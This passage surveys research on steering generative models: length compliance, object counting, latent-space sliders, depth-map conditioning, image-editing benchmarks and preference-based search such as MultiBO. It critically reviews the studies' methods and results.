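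Compliance also depended on how the request was phrased. It fell to 18.7% with the odd wording "Use no word count except N". A clearer version, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", also reduced compliance, to 36.9%, although all five human judges agreed that it meant exactly N words. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain wording and fifth with the wording that reduced compliance most. When six of the models could write any number of words from 8 to 12, they complied 89.4% of the time.

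These figures probably understate what the strongest models can do. The models tested included small ones such as GPT-4o mini, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped answers at 120 tokens. A model allowed to write a draft, count the words and correct it should do much better, but the researchers did not test that.

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial image services with requests for 1 to 100 objects. The score is roughly one minus the relative error, so drawing eight objects instead of ten earns about 0.8. The best service scored below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. These scores are not a reliable guide to the best generators of late 2026, because the OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025 and the researchers collected the others at various times up to July 2026 from services that change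 without notice.

### Can the scorers count?

An automatic scorer's errors can look like the model's failures. Concrete requests reduce this risk. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) arranges requests in three levels, from a broad aim such as more redundancy down to a surface rule such as including the text "(i.e.,". A program can check the surface rule with certainty, but few users would ask for it.

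Chang and colleagues chose formulas because anyone can verify the result. They also asked a language model to compare originals with rewrites, and its agreement with the formulas ranged from 67% for variety of vocabulary to 84% for length. A word count is hardly open to dispute, so some of the disagreement must come from the language model or from the question it was given, which asked which text was more "verbose". But a formula can also reward the wrong thing. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model wrote "totally getting roasted" and padded the story with adverbs and interjections. The formality score, which depends on parts of speech and not on the slang itself, fell as requested, but the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33 and the text became almost three school grades harder.

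Programs often miscount the objects in a picture. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) reports a score of 79.3% for a set of 2,280 images when people did the counting. The score was 83.5% or 85.0% when a small Gemma model counted, depending on whether its instructions allowed it to reject unclear images. Wadhwa and colleagues combined three detection programs and found that using any one of them alone shifted the overall score by at least 0.10. Their human annotators also struggled with crowded pictures, with high agreement up to 25 objects but poor agreement above 75.

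In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) had people count the objects in 3,088 images from five open models without seeing the prompts. When the prompts asked for 12 to 30 objects, the models drew exactly the right number between 0% and 21% of the time. One detection program had found fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s images when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, but people counted more in the images for 25.

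A low rate of exact matches doesn't show whether a model ignores the requested number or follows it loosely. Average error doesn't show this either, since a model that always drew sixteen objects would have a relative error of only 0.27 on these requests. Yue and Vance therefore generated pairs of images from the same starting noise with different numbers in the prompt, and checked how often the larger request produced more objects, excluding ties. For requests from 2 to 8, this happened in 80% to 99% of pairs. For requests from 12 to 25, it happened in 78% of pairs for Qwen-Image and 73% for FLUX.2 [klein], about what they would expect from a model whose counts center on the requested number but are often off by a third or so. The rate was 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev, where 50% would mean no relationship between the number requested and the number drawn.

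Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can draw large groups of objects. When Yue and Vance started it from noise that contained a faint grid of the right number of objects, it drew the requested number in 59% of images, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. If the producible set includes pictures made from such noise, then much of the loss on these requests comes from the steerability gap, because the model could make the pictures but rarely did so from the prompt alone.

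## Do sliders, reference images and direct edits give users more control?

Yue and Vance showed with their faint grids that another kind of input can produce pictures that a prompt rarely does. Ordinary users can't edit the starting noise, but many tools offer sliders, accept sketches or reference images, or let people change part of an existing picture. These controls may let users get outputs they couldn't get before, or may make it easier to find ones that were already possible.

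### Making a slider from a latent space

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found a way to make sliders for a trained GAN without labelling any images. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For StyleGAN, the program draws many random latent vectors and converts each into the second vector, w, that controls the layers. The first principal component is the direction in which the w vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA on the original random vectors would be useless, because they are spread equally in all directions.

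Each component becomes a slider. If the columns of V are the components and x lists the slider positions, the edited face comes from the vector

w′ = w + Vx

All sliders start at zero. Setting the third slider to 2 adds twice the third component to w, and the generator redraws the face.

The first few sliders have the largest effects. In the models that Härkönen and colleagues tested, only about the first 20 components changed viewpoint and layout. For StyleGAN2, the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 made subtle changes. When the researchers held the first eight components of a cat picture constant and randomized the other 504, the cat kept its pose while its fur and background changed. Holding eight random directions constant preserved almost nothing.

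The procedure uses no labels for age, glasses or any other feature, so a person has to move each slider, see what changes and name it. One slider often changes several features, partly because PCA chooses directions only by how much spread they capture. Suppose smiling and head rotation lie at right angles in the latent space and account for equal spread. Any other pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane captures just as much, so PCA may return two mixtures of smiling and turning instead of one direction for each. The second component for StyleGAN2's faces mixes head rotation with apparent gender.

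Changing one feature can also change others that appear with it in the training photographs. A slider that made cars sportier also put them on an open road, perhaps because advertisers photograph sports cars there. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

Applying a component to only some of the layers reduces such side effects. The component that mixed rotation with gender gave a purer rotation when applied to only the first three layers. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) still found GANSpace's edits highly entangled in some cases. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent and not merely uncorrelated, gave cleaner edits.

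Some sliders work only on certain faces. One that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child. The generator may be unable to draw a wrinkled child, which would be a producibility gap. Or it may be able to draw one, but only from a latent vector that this slider doesn't reach, which would be a steerability gap.

### What extra sliders cost

Dang and colleagues used GANSpace to make the sliders for GANSlider. Some sliders were plain, and others showed five small preview faces along their length. Each of the 138 participants did 14 tasks, one for each slider type with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. For each task, the program picked a random face, moved every slider by a random amount to create a target, and returned the sliders to the middle. Participants then tried to turn the first face into the target.

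The sliders could therefore reproduce every target exactly. Participants also started from the right random face, which is like having the right seed, so all the remaining error came from how they used the sliders. Because every target was reproducible, the study can't show how close ten sliders would bring someone to a face of their own choosing, which the sliders almost certainly couldn't reproduce exactly.

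Each additional plain slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, so ten sliders took roughly five times as many as one. With more sliders, people also took longer, ended further from the target, and found it harder to tell what each slider did. Everyone did the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, so they had the most practice when they reached ten sliders, but were probably also the most tired.

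With plain sliders, participants tended to start at the top and work down, and their first moves often took them away from the target because they had to move a slider to learn its effect. With previews, they went more directly to the sliders they needed and overshot less often. According to the study's fitted model, each extra slider added only about 7% more actions with previews. But people were not significantly faster or more accurate, because they needed time to look at the previews, which also took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update.

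Dang and colleagues recommend showing users at most three to five sliders at once, far fewer than the 100 components needed to describe a StyleGAN2 image's overall appearance. Adding sliders lets users reach more images but makes any particular image harder to find, unless an algorithm helps set the sliders. Clear labels, the improvement participants suggested most often, might raise the limit somewhat.

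### A map and a mixing palette

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, replaced most of the sliders with a map. Their program generates thousands of samples and arranges them so that similar ones lie close together. The user places one marker at a starting point, z₀, and two more on contrasting examples, such as older and younger faces. The program then computes

z_new = z₀ + α(z_pos − z_neg)

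The user sets the step size, α, with the one remaining slider. With this method, the user needs examples of the desired change but doesn't have to name it.

A "mixing palette" allows finer changes. It shows the current output surrounded by its neighbours and blends their latent vectors, giving more weight to the closer ones. Under one weighting rule, neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 contribute 57%, 29% and 14%. Dragging a neighbour closer increases its share. Moving around a fixed arrangement reaches only a two-dimensional surface of blends, so the user has to rearrange the neighbours to get others.

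Li and colleagues describe three use cases. In one, they used StyleGAN2 to build a direction for ageing, but its far end also made a woman's face look male. They fixed this by rearranging the examples behind the "younger" marker. In another, they used the diffusion model SDXL to move between six styles of chair. Averaging the latent vectors of finished chairs tends to give a blurred picture, so the program adds noise to the average and denoises it again. Generating a whole sequence of chairs takes several seconds. These two cases show that the method can work on different kinds of generator when its inventors use it.

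In the third case, an engineer, the only outside user, spent 40 minutes designing parts for kirigami structures, which are cut from flat sheets and unfold into three dimensions. The map showed four-sided shapes, and a geometric solver, not a learned generator, turned each shape into a cutting pattern. The engineer found the map useful for jumping between very different shapes, but preferred moving a shape's corners directly to blending it with its neighbours in the palette. Li and colleagues didn't compare PolyGandr with sliders or prompts, or measure how close anyone came to a goal, so it remains unknown whether a map gives people more control.

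### Sliders for a language model

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) adapted the GANSpace method to text. Their program has a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, answer the same prompt 30 times. The program averages the activations in one layer over each answer and runs PCA on the 30 resulting vectors. A second language model compares texts from the two ends of each component and names the component, for example "Formality" or "Urgency". When the user moves a slider, the program adds that component to the activations while the model writes a new draft.

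Sixteen people revised the same five drafts with sliders and with written instructions. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per draft with sliders and 5.7 with instructions, and all 16 found the sliders less mentally demanding. They rated their own success about the same with both methods, at a median of 6 out of 7. Their ratings of whether a slider changed only what its label described were not significantly above neutral, which suggests that the sliders sometimes changed other things too.

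Fifteen of the 16 people said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One person who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable noticed a slider called "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". The sliders seem to have helped with the instruction gap by suggesting words that people lacked. They may also have changed what people wanted, in which case a high success rating would not mean that the text matched the original intention.

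*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) compared a chatbot's outputs with preferences people had stated beforehand. Fourteen participants rated themselves on scales such as budget to luxury, then asked the chatbot for gift ideas, restaurants, recipes or holiday plans. The correlation between their preferences and its suggestions was 0.46 when they could use a slider to adjust the model's activations along the relevant scale, compared with 0.11 when they used prompts alone.

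This comparison gave the slider an advantage, because the slider controlled exactly the preference the study measured, while people using prompts had to think to mention that preference. The calculation also seems to count several replies to the same person as separate data points, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Participants didn't report significantly more satisfaction or control with the slider than with prompts.

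### A better interface or a better model?

*Expressive Communication* (Louie, Engel and Huang, 2021) tested how much a better interface helps compared with a better model. Twenty-six people composed 15-second piano pieces to convey the feeling of an illustrated card. To compare models, participants chose among random pieces from PerformanceRNN and among random pieces from the more capable Music Transformer. To compare interfaces, they used Music Transformer with two different interfaces. One offered complete random pieces, while the other let them build a piece from three five-second chunks and ask for options that were, for example, slower, higher or more dissonant.

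The composers made over 100 pieces. Listeners compared 51 pairs, giving 1,020 judgements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the listeners' average preference for the better interface or model and how the composers' own ratings changed.

| | Better interface | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners: conveys the feeling | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Listeners: sounds musical | 0.58 (doubtful) | 0.38 |
| Composers: control | 2.58 to 5.00 | 2.32 to 2.64 |
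| Composers: ownership | 2.42 to 4.80 | 2.28 to 2.84 |

The paper prints the 0.58 with a minus sign, although it reports that listeners preferred the pieces made with the better interface. The 0.58 is also too large for the test statistic reported with it. If these ratings varied about as much as the others, the real figure would be about 0.26.

The better interface made composers feel much more in control, but it made only a modest difference to listeners, whose average preference was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a weak preference. The composers noticed no significant difference in how well the pieces expressed the card. The results don't show that interfaces generally matter more than models, because the effect sizes depend on which two interfaces and two models the researchers chose.

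The interface helped most when the model rarely produced the desired feeling by chance. Music Transformer tends to produce steady, coherent music. Steering helped with fear and conflict, but for sad or curious pieces, choosing among random samples worked just as well. Users can find a common kind of output in a small random batch, but they may never see a rare kind.

### Adding what words leave out

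A slider is useful only if it controls a feature the user cares about. No slider is likely to control how the kerb dips at Alice's corner, but she could draw it. She could also supply a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. Even a coarse map of 64 × 64 squares with 16 possible distances could hold 16,384 bits, compared with at most 312 for twenty words. A real map holds much less information, because neighbouring squares usually have similar depths, but it can still specify where each house stands and how steeply its roof slopes.

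Li and colleagues list ControlNet and T2I-Adapter among the methods that let users guide diffusion models with poses, depth maps, edges and similar inputs. ControlNet leaves the original model unchanged and adds a trainable copy of the layers that analyse the noisy image. The copy also receives the user's map and passes its results back to the original model. The connections between the two start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. Training on pictures paired with their maps gradually adjusts the connections until the model's noise predictions fit both the map and the prompt.

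A depth map contains no colours or materials, so Alice would still need words or a reference image for those. An old photograph of the street would supply them, but it would also include the weather, the parked cars and the fading of the print. The generator might copy details she doesn't want unless she tells it to copy only the houses. Images and words therefore work well together, which may be why people rated drawing plus text the best way to ask for changes to a picture.

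SDEdit, an early method of editing with diffusion models, starts from a picture instead of pure noise. It adds noise to the picture up to an intermediate step, using the equation for mixing an image with noise with the picture as x₀, and then denoises the result with a new prompt. If ᾱ_t is 0.5 at that step, the picture and the noise have equal weights of 0.71. If ᾱ_t is 0.1, the picture's weight is 0.32 and the noise's is 0.95. More noise gives the model more freedom to follow the prompt but preserves less of the original.

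This trade-off applies to the whole picture, even if the user wants to change only a door. The user can avoid this by marking a region, if the tool generates new content only inside it and copies the rest from the original. The tool then can't spoil anything outside the region, but if the user asks for a tree, it also can't extend the tree's shadow past the region's edge.

Instruction-based editors such as InstructPix2Pix take a picture and a request such as "make the door green". The original picture supplies everything that should stay the same, so the request only has to describe the change. The user doesn't need to mark a region, but the model has to infer where the change should end.

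### How well editing works in 2026

In 2023, Weisz and colleagues described Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as tools that offered a gallery of images and left editing to programs such as Photoshop. Leading image models now edit pictures on request. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), human evaluators generally judge whether the edit follows the instruction, whether the rest of the picture stays consistent with the original, and whether the image quality is good.

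In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings for five leading editors on 1,315 deliberately difficult edits. An edit counted as successful only if it averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on every criterion. With five raters, that requires at least three top marks on each criterion. The table shows the percentage of edits that passed.

| | Followed instruction | Kept the rest | Image quality | All three |
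|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0 | 42.1 | 38.0 | 22.3 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9 | 39.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 19.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4 | 38.4 | 28.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 5.7 |

GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions about as well as Seedream but usually changed other things too. When the researchers wrote the instructions by hand, Nano Banana 2 succeeded at nearly 80% of colour changes. Even the best models rarely succeeded with more than 20% of edits to pictures of buildings or nature, so Alice's edits to her street would probably fail.

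The success rate for everyday edits is probably much higher, because Agrawal and colleagues chose pictures and instructions to expose weaknesses. OpenAI's models have also improved. In *MIEScore* (2026), which collected human ratings of 12 editors on tasks that combine several images, GPT-Image-2 was among the most reliable at preserving what it should. The same model averaged 4.74 for single-image edits, apparently on a five-point scale, in *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026). This high average is compatible with TECCI's low success rates because the tasks differ and TECCI counts only edits that are nearly perfect in every respect.

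### Which gap does a failed edit belong to?

TECCI gives each editor a fixed instruction once, and raters compare the result with that instruction. Nobody is pursuing a goal of their own. A failed edit may reflect a producibility gap, or a steerability gap that different wording, a marked region or another seed would close, and the benchmark score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The wording of a prompt can make a large difference to the image. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult text-to-image tasks, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. The image model was the same, so it was already capable of making the better images. But some of the tasks require calculation or other reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have done part of that work before the image model started, so an ordinary user might not get the same gain by phrasing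 the request more clearly. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, brought almost no overall improvement.

*GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two gaps for AI agents that use editing software. Each of its 500 tasks has a starting image and a target made with a hidden list of tools and settings, so the software can produce every target. Except for the smallest models, agents that were given the tools and settings and wrote them out as a program passed 99% to 100% of the time. When agents saw the target and were told which tools to use but not the settings, the best one passed 19% of tasks by writing programs and 33% by using the software's ordinary interface. They knew how to use the tools but misjudged how strongly to apply each effect.

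GPT-6.1's success rate rose from 17% to 47% when it received measurements of how the target differed from the starting image. The benchmark tests agents, not people, so these rates don't show how well a human editor would do. Still, people who ask others to edit their photographs describe the look they want without saying how much to adjust. In two online communities for such requests, 99% to 100% of the posts named no tool.

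Many editing benchmarks would miss this kind of error because their AI judges are poor at assessing amounts. One benchmark's judge passed 84% of correct edits, but also 55% of edits at half the right strength and 58% at triple the right strength.

Editing has probably closed a good part of the gap for changes that are easy to name or point to, such as the colour of a door. In the copying experiments, every new prompt risked losing what was already right. Editing avoids this major handicap only if the editor leaves the rest of the image alone. If each edit had a 42.1% chance of preserving the rest almost perfectly, as Nano Banana Pro's did in TECCI, the chance of three in a row doing so would be only about 7%. Users can undo bad edits to stop the damage from building up, but with a 22.3% chance of full success each time, they would need 4.5 attempts per change on average. In practice, some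 changes would work immediately and others might never work.

A direct test would repeat the copying experiment with editing allowed. An editor would change a picture using a hidden series of instructions, then people would see the pictures from before and after and try to turn the first into the second. As in the original experiment, any remaining distance between their result and the target would measure the steerability gap.

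## Can users reach a target by choosing among outputs?

People can often recognise a better output that they could not have described, as Alice could recognise the dip in the kerb at her corner. Editing tools require her to name, draw or point to each change. If a program instead shows her several pictures, asks which is closest to what she wants and uses her answer to decide what to show next, she needs no words or drawings. A choice between two pictures conveys at most 1 bit, so it matters a lot which pictures the program shows her.

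### Breeding pictures

The idea of steering a program by choosing among its outputs goes back to the Blind Watchmaker, which the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in the 1980s. The program showed a set of designs, the user picked one, and the program made a new set by varying that design at random. In this method, called interactive evolution, a person's choices replace natural selection. Its main problem is fatigue, because reaching a particular design can take many generations and people tire after a few. The website Picbreeder divided the work among its users by letting them start from pictures that others had already evolved.

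*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the latent vectors of a GAN. A GAN trained on faces turns almost any latent vector into a face, so users waste less time on meaningless pictures. The program starts with 20 random vectors of 20 numbers each and shows the 20 resulting images. The user selects the promising ones and sets the strength of mutation with a slider. To make a new vector, the program takes each number at random from one of two selected parents, and half the time it also adds random noise. Each generation includes two completely new vectors to introduce new features.

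Sixteen volunteers used the program for at least ten generations to recreate a shoe and then a face. They got close to the shoe, often within a few generations, but usually matched only a few characteristics of the face. Bontrager and colleagues note that people are less fussy about shoes. The program had also generated the target shoes itself, whereas the target faces came from photographs that the generator may not have been able to reproduce. A producibility gap may therefore explain some of the shortfall with faces.

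The published algorithm mutates the selected pictures as well as their offspring, so users sometimes lost their best picture. Repeated mutation also produces latent vectors unlike those used in training, which is probably why the images developed more flaws as the search went on. The numbers in these vectors start with a variance of 1. At the strongest setting, mutation adds an average of 0.5 to the variance each generation, which would raise it to about 6 after ten generations.

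### Learning from every comparison

Interactive evolution keeps no record of earlier choices except the surviving pictures. If Alice rejects every flat roof in the second round, the program may still offer her one in the sixth. Preferential Bayesian optimization, a method from 2007, uses all her earlier comparisons to estimate how well each option would satisfy her and to choose which ones to show next.

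The program has users compare pictures because people are poor at rating them consistently. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020) point out in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* that users need some idea of what other pictures are possible before they can rate one out of ten. Their scale may also drift during the search or depend too much on the first pictures they saw. Choosing the better of two pictures avoids most of these problems.

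Let f(x) be Alice's satisfaction with the picture at setting x. The program can't observe f, so it starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible functions. This treats f(x) at each setting as an unknown number with a normal distribution. Similar settings should give her similar satisfaction, so their values are correlated, for example by

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

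where ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

The program also needs a rule that connects f to her choices. A common one assumes that she judges each picture with a random error of standard deviation σ, so the probability that she prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.2 and A is better by 0.3, she picks A about 86% of the time. If the two are equally good, she picks A half the time.

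After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of functions that fit the user's answers. The exact distribution is hard to compute, so programs usually approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable function.

The last part is a rule for choosing what to show next. Expected improvement is a popular one:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

Here f* is Alice's estimated satisfaction with the best picture so far. A setting scores well if her predicted satisfaction with its picture is high, or if the prediction is so uncertain that she might like the picture much more than the best one so far.

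### Three rounds with one slider

Suppose one slider sets the slope of the roofs at 0 (flat), 25, 50, 75 or 100 (very steep), and the roofs on Alice's street had a slope of about 70. The program starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every position. With ℓ = 25, the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring positions and 0.14 between positions two steps apart. Let σ be 0.2.

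The program first shows her 25 and 75, and she picks 75. Its estimate rises to 0.51 for 75 and falls to −0.51 for 25. The estimate for 100 also rises, to 0.35, because 100 is next to 75. The estimate for 50 stays at 0 because 50 is equally close to 25 and 75.

Among the positions not yet shown, the expected improvement is 0.30 for 100, 0.19 for 50 and 0.09 for 0. The estimate for 50 is the most uncertain, but that doesn't make up for it being lower than the estimate for 100. So the program shows her 75 and 100, and she picks 75 again.

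The estimate for 100 drops to 0.01. The estimate for 50 rises to 0.35, although Alice has never seen that output, because if satisfaction falls on the steep side of 75, it is more likely to be high on the other side. Expected improvement is now 0.20 for 50 and 0.06 for 0, so the third pair is 75 and 50. Alice picks 75 again.

| Estimated satisfaction | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
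| After she prefers 75 to 25 | −0.35 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| After she prefers 75 to 100 | −0.30 | −0.36 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| After she prefers 75 to 50 | −0.25 | −0.48 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

After three answers, 75 is well ahead, and the program never had to show her a flat roof. It could now try smaller steps around 75.

### Too many dimensions

The method relies on each answer giving information about other settings. With many sliders, most settings are too far apart for that. If there are ten sliders, each with the same range and ℓ as the roof slider, two settings a typical distance apart have a correlation of about two in a million, so an answer about one reveals almost nothing about the other. Raising ℓ makes each answer informative about a larger region, but the program then misses fine differences.

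Koyama and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 dimensions, far below the 512 of StyleGAN's latent space. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to search only a small part of the space at a time.

Koyama and colleagues let the user search the space of settings one two-dimensional slice at a time. Each slice is centred on the best setting so far and extends to the setting with the highest expected improvement. The program chooses the slice's second direction, at right angles to the first, to maximise the average expected improvement across the slice. The user sees a grid of pictures from the slice, typically five by five, and clicks the best one. The grid then zooms in on that picture, covering a quarter of the previous area. After four clicks, the program records that the user prefers the final picture to those at the centre and corners of the slice, then builds a new slice.

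In simulations with 5 to 20 dimensions, this method took far fewer rounds than an earlier one in which users searched along a line. Six people then used it to adjust 12 colour settings in photographs. They reported being satisfied in 11 of 12 tasks, after an average of 5.36 slices, or about 80 seconds at 14.8 seconds per slice. The study had no comparison group using ordinary sliders, and the participants only had to make a photograph appealing. Many settings would do that, so their task was much easier than Alice's. Koyama and colleagues also expect the grid to work less well for sound, because people can't take in 25 sounds at a glance.

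*Human-in-the-Loop Differential Subspace Search in High-Dimensional Latent Space* (Chiu, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds directions in latent space by analysing the generator around the current picture. The program computes the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each latent number changes slightly. It then uses singular value decomposition to sort the directions by how strongly they affect the output. It picks one at random, with odds based on the strength of its effect, and offers it as a single slider. The user moves the slider to the best picture, and the program repeats the analysis there.

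The directions in Chiu and colleagues' method depend on the user's current position in the latent space, whereas GANSpace's are the same for every picture. This could help with changes such as wrinkles, which GANSpace's slider added to adults but not to a child. Chiu and colleagues report that people explored large latent spaces more efficiently with their method than with the alternatives they tested. But a direction that changes many pixels may not change anything the user cares about. In Alice's case, the method would rank a direction that turns day into night far above one that lowers the kerb.

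### Learning which features matter to the user

Nakashima, Yang and Baba (2024), in *SwipeGANSpace*, use a person's choices to find out which directions matter to that person. They reduce StyleGAN's latent space to its top 4, 8 or 16 principal components. The program shows one face at a time, and the user swipes right to prefer it to the previous face or left to prefer the previous one. Each new face changes only one component, which the program selects with a bandit algorithm. Such algorithms take their name from slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and balance options that have paid off against options they have rarely tried. The program picks the component with the highest value of

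U_i = r_i + √(α log t / N_i)

where r_i is the share of times the user preferred the new face when component i changed, N_i is the number of times the program has tried that component, t is the current round and α is 0.5. Suppose that by round 20, one component has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and another in 1 of 2. Their scores are 0.99 and 1.37, so the program tries the second one again, since two tries are too few to rule it out. Preferential Bayesian optimization then decides how far to move along the chosen component.

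In simulations, the bandit made no significant difference with 4 components but helped more with 8 and 16. The simulated targets all lay within the reduced space, so the test measured search speed, not whether a user could reach an arbitrary face.

Fourteen people then created avatars for six jobs, such as lawyer and teacher, making up to 50 comparisons for each. They rated how efficiently they reached a preferred image on a seven-point scale. With four components, the median rating was 2 points higher for the bandit version than for the versions without it. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were few participants, each used a different version for each job, and the jobs also affected the ratings. Random faces from the smaller, four-component space were also less varied, and participants complained about having to compare nearly identical images.

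### Choosing pictures in the copying experiment

Vafa and colleagues tested whether people get closer to a target by choosing images than by rewriting prompts. They recruited 500 participants and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model that let them change its latent vectors directly. As in their main study, participants had five attempts to copy an image that the model had made. Everyone began by writing a prompt. One group then rewrote the prompt four times. In each of four rounds, the others saw two variations of their current image and could choose one of them or keep the image they had.

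To make a variation, the program mixes the current latent vector z with new random noise ε:

z′ = ((1 − s)z + sε) / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The step size s determines how different the variation is. At s = 0.3, the old vector has a weight of 0.92 and the noise 0.39. At s = 1, none of the old vector remains. The division keeps the variance constant, so repeated changes don't move the vector outside the range the model can handle, which could happen in Bontrager and colleagues' program.

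One version of the program suggested random variations. The other used reinforcement learning to learn only how big a change to suggest in each round. Vafa and colleagues ran 60,000 practice sessions with a simulated user, who always chose the image closest to the goal on DreamSim, the automatic similarity score. For each round, the program tried ten step sizes and came to favour those that led to the largest gains. Bentley calls the approach "Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering" and presents it as a general way to improve steering tools.

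The table compares each person's first and last image. The goals were either images made from detailed captions or abstract patterns of geometric tiles.

| | Captions: last image closer | Captions: average gain | Tiles: last image closer | Tiles: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing, random suggestions | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
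| Choosing, learned step sizes | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

With learned step sizes, the average gain was more than twice that of rewriting. The differences between the two groups are about 2.2 to 3 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that random suggestions beat rewriting is weaker, with differences of 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors.

No human raters judged these images. DreamSim was used both to train the step sizes and to score the results, so the learned version could have scored better by fitting DreamSim's quirks. This is probably a minor problem, because a handful of step sizes leaves little room for such fitting, and the real participants chose by eye. It is still a reason for caution about the gap between learned and random suggestions.

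A more serious concern is that the people who rewrote prompts may have had to start from new noise each time. Participants in the main study did, but the preprint doesn't explicitly say so for this comparison. If these people did too, each new prompt gave them a new layout, while people choosing images could keep a good layout and improve on it. People choosing images could also reject both suggestions without penalty, whereas those rewriting prompts were judged on their last image even if an earlier one was better. In the main study, people's best image scored 23% higher than their first, but their last scored only about 9% higher.

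The experiment therefore varies two things at once. People who choose among images can also keep what is already right, while people who rewrite prompts most likely start afresh at each attempt. Researchers could separate these effects by letting people keep their noise and their best image while rewriting the prompt.

Choosing may also have less of an advantage with better models. In the main study, people who rewrote prompts for eight newer models gained 0.056 on average between their first and fifth images. That is slightly more than the 0.053 that people gained here on the same kind of goals with the best version of choosing. Choosing may have done well partly because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is bad at following prompts.

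### Fifty rounds with MultiBO

MultiBO, the system that Rajagopalan and colleagues built for people in Alice's position, uses the user's earlier choices to model what she wants, which image steering doesn't do. It starts from the best picture she could get with a prompt, shows four variations at a time and lets her select any number of them. If she selects just one, MultiBO models her choice as a random draw, using the same formula a language model uses to draw a token at a temperature of 1, with her satisfaction with each picture in place of the token scores. If her satisfaction is 1 with one picture and 0 with the other three, this formula gives her a 48% chance of picking the best one.

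MultiBO avoids searching 16,000 latent dimensions by warping the model's self-attention features, arrays of numbers that the network uses to relate different parts of the picture. It shifts, scales, rotates and shears these arrays as if they were images, then bends them locally using nine control points. It warps them only during the first fifth of the denoising steps, when the layout is still forming. Six numbers can describe the overall transformation, and 18 can describe the movement of the nine points in two directions, so a single warp has about 24 dimensions.

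In each round, the program finds the setting with the highest expected improvement. It places four points on the line between that setting and the best one so far, then shifts each at random along the directions that seem to affect the user's satisfaction most. The options therefore range from small changes to large ones.

In experiments with SDXL and 50 rounds of choices, Rajagopalan and colleagues compared MultiBO with five existing methods for adapting image models to human preferences. MultiBO came closer to the target, as expected, because most of the other methods aim for images that people in general would like and have no information about the target. The fairest comparison is with DEMON, which adjusts the noise used in generation and can also take a person's choices as feedback. Thirty volunteers picked the two final images closest to each target.

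| | Who or what chose | Win rate | Average opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | A person | 70.8% | 3.58 |
| MultiBO | An automatic score with access to the target | 31.8% | 2.27 |
| DEMON | A person | 15.6% | 1.66 |

DEMON stalled after about 30 rounds. A version of MultiBO that searched a 100-dimensional slice of the latent space did worse than the standard version, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.55 on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. Both results support searching in fewer dimensions.

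The number of pictures shown per round also mattered. After 50 rounds, the LPIPS difference was 0.68 with two pictures, 0.55 with four, 0.54 with six and 0.64 with ten. People apparently chose less reliably among ten, although a choice among more pictures conveys more information in theory.

MultiBO guided by a person achieved a lower LPIPS difference from the target than MultiBO guided by LPIPS itself, 0.55 against 0.59. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things that automatic measures miss. That would explain why the volunteers preferred the results, but not why human guidance also produced better LPIPS scores. LPIPS may be a misleading guide while a picture is still far from the target, or the gap may be partly luck, since there were only three trials per target.

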